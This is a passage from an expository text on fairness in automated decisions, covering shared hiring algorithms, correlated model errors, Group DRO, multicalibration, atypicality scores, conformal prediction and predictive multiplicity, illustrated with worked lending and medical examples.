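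*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It analyses about 4 million job applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the software company pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each job compared their play with that of current employees. The models recommended against 42 per cent of applications on average, and employers rarely considered those applicants further.

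The models rejected every application from 10 per cent of the people who applied for four jobs and from 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If each job had independently rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. In a more careful comparison using each job's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in many applications.

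Some of this repeated rejection may be deserved, since a weak candidate would do badly with independent employers too. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the fictitious candidates were designed to be about equally appealing, so sensible employers had much less reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many of the people pymetrics repeatedly rejected were good candidates.

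When the researchers had 495 of the company's models score 939 applicants, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions.

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, makes a similar complaint. In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), five people told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. They blame discrimination by its recommendation system. The court has not yet decided whether they are right, but it provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000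 did. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that it made none of the decisions and that its customers choose and configure the features.

Models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants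 got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had selected applicants independently. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuited to the job.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation would appear among any forecasters, because an unexpected event surprises them all.

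Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared models usually do not increase the number of people who are rejected everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. When the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, so one rejection does not lead to rejection everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market like this and found that, with a single shared model, the people who found work got jobs they liked better, and those who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage.

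Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent judgements contain more information than one judgement repeated. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. A shared model may also reject the same people each time they apply for work. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this as a bottleneck that can cut people off from many opportunities in life at once.

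The argument from a fixed number of jobs is also less convincing for loans, bail and many welfare benefits. A bank can usually lend to everyone whose score is above its cut-off, so it need not refuse one applicant to approve another. Hedden and Raghavan agree that when everyone above a fixed score succeeds, using different algorithms will leave fewer people out. But the algorithms would have to differ in relevant ways, such as in the information they use. If every lender records only that a seasonal worker's income is irregular, all of them may refuse her even though each has built its own model. She could get a loan if just one lender also asked what she does for a living.

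## Training models for the groups they serve worst

Empirical risk minimisation can produce a model that misjudges every member of a small group, if that keeps the average error low. A bank that compared models by their results for the worst-served group would prefer a model that misjudged only half of that small group, even if the model made more mistakes about everyone else.

### Minimising the largest group loss

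Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, builds this comparison into training. Developers sort the training records into *k* groups, and the method looks for the model *f* whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

minimise, over all models *f*, the largest of *L*₁(*f*), *L*₂(*f*), …, *L*ₖ(*f*)

Here *L*₁(*f*) is the average loss over the records in group 1, and likewise for the other groups. The groups usually combine a feature with the outcome, such as renters who repaid and renters who defaulted. If renters were a single group and most of those in the data had defaulted, a model could score well on that group by refusing them all.

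Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give an equivalent form that is easier to train. Each group gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the model minimises the weighted sum of the losses under the least favourable choice of weights. That choice puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss. In practice the weights shift gradually, in a loop:

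1. Calculate the average loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by *e* to the power of (step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss, and start again.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.9 and 0.2, a step size of 1 multiplies the weights by about 2.46 and 1.22. After rescaling they are 0.67 and 0.33, so the next adjustment counts the group with the higher loss twice as heavily as the other. If that group's loss later falls below the other's, its weight decreases.

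This loop can fail with large neural networks. They can often fit every training record, including those of the smallest group, so every group's training loss falls close to zero and no high-loss group remains to be given more weight. But the network may have fitted the smallest group's records by memorising their peculiarities, in which case it will still make errors on new members of that group.

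Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who adapted Group DRO to large networks in 2020, dealt with this through regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. They either used stronger weight decay than usual, which penalises large internal numbers in the model, or stopped training early. Together with Group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the listed group the model serves worst) by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, also note that a low worst-group loss in training does not carry over to new data unless developers tune the weight decay.

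The advice to use regularisation partly conflicts with Feldman's finding that memorising a single record can help the next person of the same rare type. Regularisation suits a group whose members share a pattern that the model can learn without memorising each record. It may make the model worse for a lone deep-sea diver, whose record is the only evidence about people like her.

Many experiments use two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, a model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so an ordinary model relies on the background. In CelebA, the model has to identify whether a celebrity has blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Jo and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on Waterbirds overall but 62.6 per cent on the worst group, while Group DRO reached 92.7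 per cent overall and 90.6 per cent on the worst group. On CelebA, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to 89.3 per cent and lowered overall accuracy from 94.9 to 92.6 per cent. On both datasets, accuracy improved greatly for the worst-served groups, but the model made more mistakes on typical images.

A loss of overall accuracy is harder to see when researchers average over groups instead of people. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, with six groups defined by race and income. The test data had a different mix of education levels from the training data. The model with ordinary training was right for 8 per cent of the worst group, and the model trained with Group DRO was right for 56 per cent. The researchers say that such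 gains typically reduce mean accuracy, but their own average rose from 55 to 70 per cent. That average gives each group equal weight, so 501 high earners in the smallest group count as much as 30,301 lower-earning white people in the largest. Accuracy over all the people tested could still have fallen.

A developer could also collect more records from the smaller groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that exact balance is not always necessary. In their mathematical model with four groups, equal numbers from each group gave an average group accuracy of 92.1 per cent, and the best tenth of the mixtures they tried reached at least 91.8 per cent.

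### Guessing the groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training record, and many institutions don't have these labels. They may never have asked about ethnicity or disability, or realised that a feature such as seasonal work mattered. Researchers have therefore developed two-stage methods that guess the groups and then train a model to serve them.

Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the records the first got wrong. A method called GEORGE instead takes the records with each outcome, clusters those that a first model represents similarly, and runs Group DRO on the clusters.

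*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for such methods. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 46.9 per cent with ordinary training, 81.1 with Just Train Twice, which guesses the groups, and 88.9 with Group DRO, which uses true group labels. Guessing therefore achieved most of the improvement that true labels did. Small differences between these figures mean little, because the studies used different set-ups. For example, ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 74.9 per cent in this collection but 62.6 in Jo and colleagues' paper.

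Wang and colleagues' method measures how clearly each record resembles others with the same outcome, splits the data at the median, and trains the model to do equally well on both halves. It averaged 87.0 per cent accuracy on the worst groups of three datasets, against 83.4 for Group DRO with true group labels. But its final step refits the model's last layer on held-out data with true group labels. When the researchers refitted that layer on training images instead, the Waterbirds result fell from 92.5 to 73.8 per cent. The smallest group had only 56 training images, which the model had already seen. The method's mathematical guarantee also extends to the true groups only if the guessed groups resemble them, and the researchers did not measure how closely they did.

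*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) used no true labels. The study worked with TabPFN, a model that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from tables of data. To assess a credit applicant, TabPFN compares the application with past records and gives each record a share of its attention. The predicted chance of default is the total share given to past defaulters.

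This lets researchers see whose records decide a case. In a simulation with two small groups, each 5 per cent of the training data, the median member of a small group had only 23 per cent of the model's attention go to records from their own group. Kim and colleagues clustered the training records to guess the groups, then used Group DRO to adjust 8,320 of the model's 53 million internal numbers. The median share rose to 56 per cent.

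They then tested the method on five datasets, covering incomes, bank marketing, credit-card defaults, online shopping and taxi trips, and on American census survey data about incomes in three states. The table gives average worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Five datasets | Incomes, same state | Incomes, different state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN without adjustment | 47.94% | 66.80% | 64.17% |
| TabPFN adjusted with guessed groups | 72.57% | 71.06% | 68.32% |
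| TabPFN adjusted with true groups | 73.66% | 77.24% | 76.88% |
| Ordinary network, Group DRO with true groups | 71.79% | 78.00% | 75.99% |

On the five datasets, TabPFN scored 73.66 per cent with the true groups and 72.57 with guessed ones, so guessing lowered its score by about one point. The network in the last row scored 71.79 with the true groups, but it had to learn each task from scratch, so its lower score doesn't show that guessed groups work better. Guessing lowered the score by six points on incomes within a state and by more than eight when the model moved to another state.

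The result also depends on the number of clusters. Worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 72.57 per cent with two clusters for each outcome, the number an automatic test selected every time, and 61.39 per cent with eight.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several remedies under harsher conditions than their inventors usually did. They used small sets of images in which a misleading feature almost always accompanied the right answer. They ran the methods that need group labels once with true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that clusters explanations of a model's decisions. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to correct it generally did better than Group DRO and other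 standard methods. The most consistent of them adds altered copies of images to the training data so that the misleading feature no longer predicts the answer.

Delzer and Bender also found that developers could not reliably choose settings, such as the amount of regularisation, when the held-out data contained few minority examples. If the data include only ten people from a group, each one changes the group's measured accuracy by ten points. A setting that gives 70 per cent accuracy across the whole group will often score 60 or 80 per cent on those ten people by chance, so a developer can easily pick the wrong setting.

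### When the minority group itself changes

Even accurate group labels protect only the kinds of group members that appear in the training data. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training models on blond men without glasses and testing them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3 per cent in the usual test to 59.8 per cent, and another method's fell from 91.0 to 56.3 per cent.

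How much Group DRO's score falls depends on how the data change. When the researchers rotated the images of one group of handwritten digits by 90 degrees, its score fell from 73.1 to 65.9 per cent. On Waterbirds, where they trained on one kind of waterbird and tested on another, its score fell by only about two points after they corrected some mislabelled birds.

A bank could have the same problem if all the seasonal workers in its records were fruit pickers and the new applicants were ski instructors. To address this, Jo and colleagues make training harder by slightly altering the model's internal representation of each record in the direction that raises the loss most, allowing larger alterations for smaller groups. This raised accuracy for the blond men with glasses from 59.8 to 72.1 per cent.

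Shen and colleagues improved on this in September 2026 by learning from held-out data how much alteration each group needs. They reached 82.8 per cent on the glasses test, compared with 59.2 per cent for Group DRO in their own runs. They also tried the method on filtering abusive online comments, where the hardest group was abusive comments that mention Black people. Unlike the training comments, the test comments all mentioned white people as well. Group DRO caught 34.8 per cent of these comments and one version of the new method caught 59.5 per cent, but accuracy over all comments fell from 87.8 to 78.5 per cent.

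### Multicalibration

Group DRO is awkward to use when people belong to several groups at once, as a 28-year-old farm worker who rents her home does. A model could be accurate on average for farm workers, renters and people under 30, yet make poor predictions for young renters. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks all the listed groups together, however much they overlap.

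Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every listed group, not only across everyone. If *Y* is 1 for borrowers who repay and 0 for those who default, then for every group *S* on the list and every score *v*:

the average of *Y* among members of *S* with score *v* is within α of *v*

Here α is a small tolerance, such as 0.05. In practice, the condition leaves out combinations of group and score that have too few people to measure.

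If a model gives 1,000 applicants a 30 per cent chance of repaying and 300 of them repay, the score is right overall. But if 200 of them are renters and 100 of those renters repay, the renters' true rate is 50 per cent and the model fails the test. The training procedure finds this mismatch, raises the renters' scores to 50 per cent, and searches for another.

Correcting the renters' scores may introduce errors into the scores of people under 30, which the procedure then has to correct. The procedure cannot cycle back to earlier scores, because every correction larger than the tolerance lowers the model's average squared error. The renters' correction lowers their average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. This is the same kind of learning error that Lundberg and colleagues separated from irreducible error.

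The list of groups can be long. A bank that asks applicants 20 yes-or-no questions could check all 800 overlapping groups defined by one or two of the answers. Dividing applicants by all 20 answers would produce more than a million separate groups, most of them empty. Developers can also check coverage within each group, meaning how often a set of predicted outcomes contains the true one.

Multicalibration and Group DRO have different aims. A multicalibrated model's scores are right on average for each group, but they may be little help in telling individuals apart. A model that gives every renter a 50 per cent chance of repaying meets the condition for renters if half of them repay, but it doesn't help a lender predict which ones will.

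### The seasonal workers

Neither method can make up for information the model does not receive. The bank that recorded only irregular income could not tell the 100 seasonal workers, who repaid, from the 900 borrowers who defaulted.

Any model has to treat these borrowers alike, but it can approve them at random. If it approves each of them with probability *p*, it is right about a share *p* of the seasonal workers and a share 1 − *p* of the others. Worst-group accuracy is the smaller of those two numbers. It is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.5, which amounts to deciding each application by coin toss. Accuracy is then 50 per cent for each group and overall, down from an overall 90 per cent with a model that refuses everyone. The bank would lend to about 50 seasonal workers and 450 people who default.

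Group DRO moves towards the same answer when the model produces scores. The usual loss for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to what happened. A score of 10 per cent therefore gives each seasonal worker a loss of 2.30 and each of the others a loss of 0.11. The loop raises the seasonal workers' weight in response, and the shared score rises with it until both groups have a loss of 0.69, at a score of 50 per cent. But only 10 per cent of these borrowers repay, so the new score is badly calibrated. The old score satisfied multicalibration for every group that the bank could define from its records.

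Guessing the groups does not help either. The ordinary model is wrong about exactly the 100 seasonal workers, so Just Train Twice would identify them perfectly in the training data. But the next seasonal worker to apply would still look the same to the model as everyone else with an irregular income.

Recording occupations would help the seasonal workers far more than group training on the old records would. Group training is more useful when the model has the relevant information but uses it poorly, or when the law forbids the bank from basing decisions on the group itself, as it often does with ethnicity.

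### Harming some without helping others

Group DRO's objective depends only on how well a model serves the worst group. Suppose the available information limits accuracy for one group to 60 per cent. A model that reaches 60 per cent for that group and 95 per cent for everyone else then ties with one that reaches only 60 per cent for everyone. Choosing the less accurate model would harm many people without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down, and a developer can avoid it by breaking ties in favour of the model that serves the next-worst group better.

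A rule of equal accuracy for all groups goes further, because here it would require the less accurate model. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many methods for making machine learning fair achieve equality in practice by making results worse for the better-served groups.

Kim and colleagues' results for Massachusetts show that group training can harm the people it is meant to help. Adjusting TabPFN with guessed groups lowered average group accuracy from 83.0 to 80.0 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 77.0 to 70.9. With true groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent, which suggests that the guessed groups caused the drop. A bank without group labels could not have measured that drop directly.

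More often some people gain while others lose. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to a small group. Switching from a model that is wrong about everyone in the group to one that is wrong about half of them prevents 100 wrong decisions. If the switch also raises the error rate for the other 9,800 applicants from 3 to 5 per cent, it adds 196 wrong decisions. Someone who wanted as few mistakes as possible would reject the switch.

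The case for it is that the original model misjudged every member of the small group. Other lenders with similar data would probably misjudge them too, so a wrong refusal could shut them out of credit altogether, whereas the additional 196 people might get loans elsewhere. This argument depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. In the coin-toss example, the bank's additional mistakes are loans to people who cannot repay, which could leave both the bank and the borrowers worse off.

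### People whom the groups leave out

All these methods depend on a list of groups, whether a person or an algorithm draws it up. Men with glasses were not a group in CelebA, so a model could score well on the usual test and still fail them. Konti and colleagues divided people by race and income, so their worst-group figure would not show that a model misjudged people with disabilities.

Longer lists help only up to a point, because a small group provides little evidence. It takes about 385 people to estimate a group's accuracy to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. A bank with one diver in its records can put her in a group of her own, but it cannot tell from her record how well the model will judge other divers. The right to be an exception, as Cen and Raghavan describe it, would cover her because it does not depend on being in a group.

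Group training can reduce wrong predictions but not undue harshness. Even people in a listed group get more accurate predictions only on average, not closer consideration of their own cases. On the credit-card data, Kim and colleagues' method with guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy from 31 to 60 per cent. The model still misjudges about four in ten members of that group, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones.

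## Detecting cases a model may be wrong about

A bank could look for the people its model still misjudges by checking only the predictions most likely to be wrong. Checking every decision by hand could also find them, but it would take so much work that the bank would have little reason to use the model. Three signals can help the bank choose which predictions to check: how much a person differs from the people in the training data, how many outcomes are plausible for that person, and whether equally accurate models disagree about them.

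### Abstaining when confidence is low

Most models provide a simpler signal, their confidence, which is the probability they assign to their chosen answer. A bank could let its model decide when that probability is above 80 per cent and have it abstain otherwise.

Abstaining usually raises overall accuracy, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model judges 900 applicants from a large group and 100 from a small one. It is right about 810 of the large group (90 per cent) and 70 of the small group (70 per cent). It then abstains on 100 people in the large group, 70 of whom it would have misjudged, and on 20 in the small group, only four of whom it would have misjudged. Its accuracy on the remaining cases rises to 97.5 per cent for the large group but falls to 67.5 per cent for the small one.

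The model is then right about 780 of the remaining 800 people in the large group (97.5 per cent) and 54 of the remaining 80 in the small group (67.5 per cent). Overall accuracy rises from 88 to about 95 per cent, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 30 points. The cut-off catches most of the mistakes about the large group because the model's confidence in them is low, but it misses most of the mistakes about the small group because the model's confidence in those is high. The bank also sets aside a larger share of the small group, 20 per cent against 11, and those applicants may wait longer for an answer.

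In 2021, Erik Jones and colleagues tested models on five sets of images and text and found that accuracy for some groups fell as the model abstained more. When they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. A bank that plans to use a confidence cut-off therefore has another reason to try this kind of training first.

### Atypicality scores

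An atypicality score measures how poorly the training data represent a person. It needs only the person's record and the data the model learned from. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the score of a record *x* as:

*a*(*x*) = −log(the largest value of *P*(*x* | *y*) over all outcomes *y*)

Here *P*(*x* | *y*) is the density of records like *x* among people with outcome *y*, or roughly how common such records are. Suppose an applicant's record has a density of 0.001 among past borrowers who repaid and 0.0001 among those who defaulted. The score uses the larger density, so it is −log(0.001), or about 6.9. An applicant whose record has a density of 0.2 among those who repaid, and less among those who defaulted, scores about 1.6.

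Nobody knows the true densities, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimated them from a neural network's internal representation of each training example. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the examples with each outcome and calculated how far out in those distributions a new example lay. For language models, they used how low a probability the model assigned to the text of the question.

In their tests on images and text, predictions about atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. This held even among predictions with similar confidence, which helps explain how a confidence cut-off can miss mistakes about unusual people. The researchers also proved that the same thing happens in a simple statistical model, and that the problem is worse with less training data.

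The score can also help explain low confidence. If the person is typical, the model has seen many similar cases, so the outcome itself may be hard to predict. For an atypical person, the model may have had too few similar examples to learn from.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used atypicality to adjust a model that classified photographs of skin conditions. The adjusted model was 69 per cent accurate for the skin-tone group it served worst, while two standard methods reached at most 63 per cent for any group. The new method did not need skin-tone labels, which one of the standard methods used. But the comparison doesn't show how much atypicality contributed to the accuracy, because the new method also corrected the model's tendency to favour common conditions. The standard methods could not change the model's answers, only its confidence in them.

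A prediction with a high score may still be correct. A deep-sea diver with a steady salary may be very unusual, but the model may still judge her correctly. The score also misses people whose unusual circumstances nobody recorded. The bank in the earlier example had 1,000 borrowers listed only as having irregular income, so the 100 seasonal workers among them would look quite typical.

### Conformal prediction

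Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible outcomes. A large set warns that the model cannot settle the case. The method works with any model and needs some past cases that the model did not train on. The most common version has four steps:

1. Set aside some records for calibration, say those of 99 past borrowers.
2. Score the model's error on each one, as 1 minus the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it gave a borrower an 80 per cent chance of repaying, the score is 0.2 if she repaid and 0.8 if she defaulted.
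3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here *n* is the number of calibration records and α is the error rate the bank will accept. With 99 records and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every outcome to which the model gives at least a 30 per cent chance.

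An applicant with a 90 per cent chance of repaying gets a set containing only "repay". One with a 60 per cent chance gets a set containing both "repay" and "default", which is a sign that the bank should look more closely.

The method has a marginal guarantee, which means one that holds on average over everybody. If *Y* is the true outcome and *C*(*X*) is the set for a person with details *X*, then:

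*P*(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof ranks the new applicant's score among those of the 99 borrowers. If she comes from the same population as they do, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case her set contains the true outcome. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, also give an upper limit on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1) when no scores tie, so coverage here is between 90 and 91 per cent.

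This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because larger errors in calibration produce larger sets. It can fail if the bank starts lending to a different kind of customer. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* that it can also fail if the bank runs several conformal methods and reports whichever set is smallest. In an extreme case, one of ten methods, chosen at random for each person, gives an empty set and the other nine list every possible outcome. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, but the bank always reports the empty set, which cannot contain the true outcome.

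When a model predicts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, the basic method puts the same margin around every prediction. The resulting intervals are all equally wide, so their width cannot show which patients the model may be wrong about. To make width useful for this, developers have to adjust the margin to how uncertain each case seems.

### How a valid guarantee can fail a minority

Suppose a method's prediction sets contain the true outcome for 94 per cent of the people in a group that makes up 95 per cent of the population, but for only 14 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, the sets contain the true outcome for 893 of the 950 in the majority and seven of the 50 in the minority. That is 900 people in total, so the method meets a guarantee of 90 per cent average coverage. The sets for the other 43 people in the minority leave out the true outcome, and if those sets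 are small, nobody has a reason to check them.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose forecasts could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but never right for those under 25. A young patient would want conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for people with exactly their details.

No useful method can promise this to everyone without making assumptions about the population. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, if people's details include continuous measurements such as exact weight, any method with such a guarantee must give almost everybody intervals of infinite average length. Nobody in the data will then match a new patient exactly, so unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we cannot use other people's records to rule out any result for that patient.

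They also considered a weaker guarantee of 95 per cent coverage for every group, however defined, that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One way to meet it is to give everyone sets with 99.5 per cent coverage. Even if all the errors fell on one group of that size, they would affect only 5 per cent of its members (0.5/10). Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this crude solution, which usually makes everyone's sets very wide.

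Gibbs and colleagues avoid the problem by promising coverage only for groups that someone lists in advance. The groups may overlap, as in multicalibration. The method replaces the single threshold from step 3 with one that depends on which groups a person belongs to. For every group on the list, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no scores tie it is at most:

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × the group's share of the population)

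With ten groups and 1,999 calibration records, a group that makes up half the population has between 90 and 91 per cent coverage. For a group that makes up 5 per cent, the upper limit is 100 per cent, so its prediction sets could be much larger than necessary. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90 per cent coverage.

When there are too many groups to list, Gibbs and colleagues' method estimates how far coverage will fall short. They tried it on predictions of violent crime in American communities and estimated that the prediction intervals would contain the true value too rarely for communities with many older people and more often than necessary for richer ones. An institution could use such estimates to decide which groups' predictions to distrust.

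*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) looks for uneven coverage by training a second model to predict whether a person's prediction set contains the true outcome. If this model predicts better on new data than assuming a 90 per cent chance for everyone, coverage must be worse for some kinds of people than for others. Finding no pattern is only weak evidence that coverage is even, because a better second model might have found one.

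### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (August 2026), Zhong, Wang and colleagues tested conformal prediction on people whose disease is especially hard to forecast. They used records from two long-running studies, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658 people). Two models used data from a single visit to forecast measurements such as brain proteins and cognitive test scores one, two and four years later. The forecast for a visit counted as correct only if every measurement fell within its predicted range.

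The researchers examined nine attributes, including genetic risk, age, race and disease severity. For each one, they chose a subgroup before looking at the results, usually the one at highest risk. They ran 68 tests, covering two models, two coverage targets and 17 combinations of study and attribute. They report that coverage fell short of the target for the chosen subgroup in 57 of the tests.

The abstract attributes all 57 failures to calibrating everyone together, but the detailed results don't support that. Calibrating everyone together failed for 44 per cent of the high-risk subgroups, while calibrating each subgroup separately failed for 71 per cent. The 57 may therefore include failures of either method.

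The table shows how often the forecasts were right for some ADNI subgroups when the target was 95 per cent. It uses the better-documented of the two models.

| Subgroup | Everyone calibrated together | Each subgroup separately | Researchers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Low score on a cognitive test (MMSE below 24) | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
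| More severe dementia (CDR-SB above 4) | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |

Each of the first three rows is based on only 40 to 45 visits, so the exact figures are uncertain. For people with two copies of the gene, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 57.8 runs from 51 to 78 per cent, which is still far below the target.

Calibrating a subgroup separately fails when it has too few patients. A 95 per cent target needs at least 19 calibration scores, because with fewer the position calculated in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. The standard method then gives an infinitely wide range. Zhong and colleagues used the largest available score instead, because a doctor can learn nothing about the patient from an infinite range. With nine scores, this gives 90 per cent coverage rather than 95. But the narrower range hides the lack of evidence, which an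 infinite range would at least have shown.

Calibrating everyone together fails for a different reason, which more data would not fix. Forecasts for the sickest patients have more very large errors, so a margin that suits the whole population is too narrow for them. Under this method, subgroups defined by genetic risk or severity fell short of the target by 6.1 percentage points on average. Subgroups defined by sex, age, education or race met the target on average, but there were shortfalls of about 5 points for people over 80 and up to 9 for people with little education.

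The repair calibrates each subgroup separately but reuses the data so that almost every patient contributes a calibration score. This raised the typical number of scores for a subgroup from about 17 to 78. The repair also never makes a subgroup's range narrower than the range for all patients together. It gave 91 per cent of the high-risk subgroups adequate coverage. It could not fully help patients who were both rare and hard to predict, such as those with the risk gene and more severe dementia, a subgroup with about 12 calibration scores.

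### The cost of larger sets

Better coverage is of little use if the sets become too large to guide a decision. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (October 2026), Zhong, Tai and colleagues measured how much larger the sets become. In simulated data with six possible heart and circulatory diagnoses, standard conformal prediction listed an average of 2.31 diagnoses per patient. Protecting every combination of sex, age, region and risk type raised this to 3.34. On images of breast tissue with four possible labels, protecting every class raised the average from 2.89 to 3.87, so most sets listed all four labels.

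The team's own method learns which patients have similar patterns of error and lets them share calibration data, without using the protected attributes. In the simulation, it listed 2.23 diagnoses on average. Coverage in each group differed from the 90 per cent target by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 14.5 for the standard method and 6.0 for full protection. That measure penalises too much coverage as heavily as too little, which counts against full protection, whose overall coverage was almost 96 per cent. The new method's results also varied, and on a set of nursery-school applications its groups were still 11.8 points from the target on average.

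Detection is also harder if nearly every patient's set contains nearly every diagnosis, because a set's size no longer shows which patients need a closer look.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined atypicality and confidence by setting separate thresholds for images with different levels of each. This improved coverage for atypical images. The average prediction set shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 labels with one conformal method but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with another, so better coverage for unusual cases does not always make sets larger.

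### When equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are about equally accurate give different predictions for the same person. Suppose a bank's borrowers answer two yes-or-no questions, and those who repay are exactly the ones who answer "yes" to just one. There are 25 people with each of the four combinations of answers. A simple model that adds up points for each answer cannot represent this pattern and gets at most 75 of the 100 people right. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shows that four different models achieve this, each misjudging a different group of 25. Which borrowers the bank misjudges therefore depends on which of the four models it happens to use.

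To look for such cases, developers choose a baseline model and a tolerance, such as one percentage point of accuracy. They then search for other models within that tolerance and compare all the models' predictions for each person. Marx and colleagues define two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developers switched to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100 per cent and discrepancy is 50 per cent.

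When two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the other model may be one percentage point worse, switching models could change up to 61 per cent of predictions. In American data on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that switching to a model only 1 per cent less accurate changed over 17 per cent of predictions, and that the predictions for 44 per cent of people depended on which model was chosen.

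For risk scores, developers can record the lowest and highest score that any competing model gives a person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) calls this the viable prediction range and finds that wide disagreement can disproportionately affect marginalised people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that scores vary especially widely for people close to the cut-off. Disagreement there may mean only that one model puts the risk just above the cut-off and another just below.

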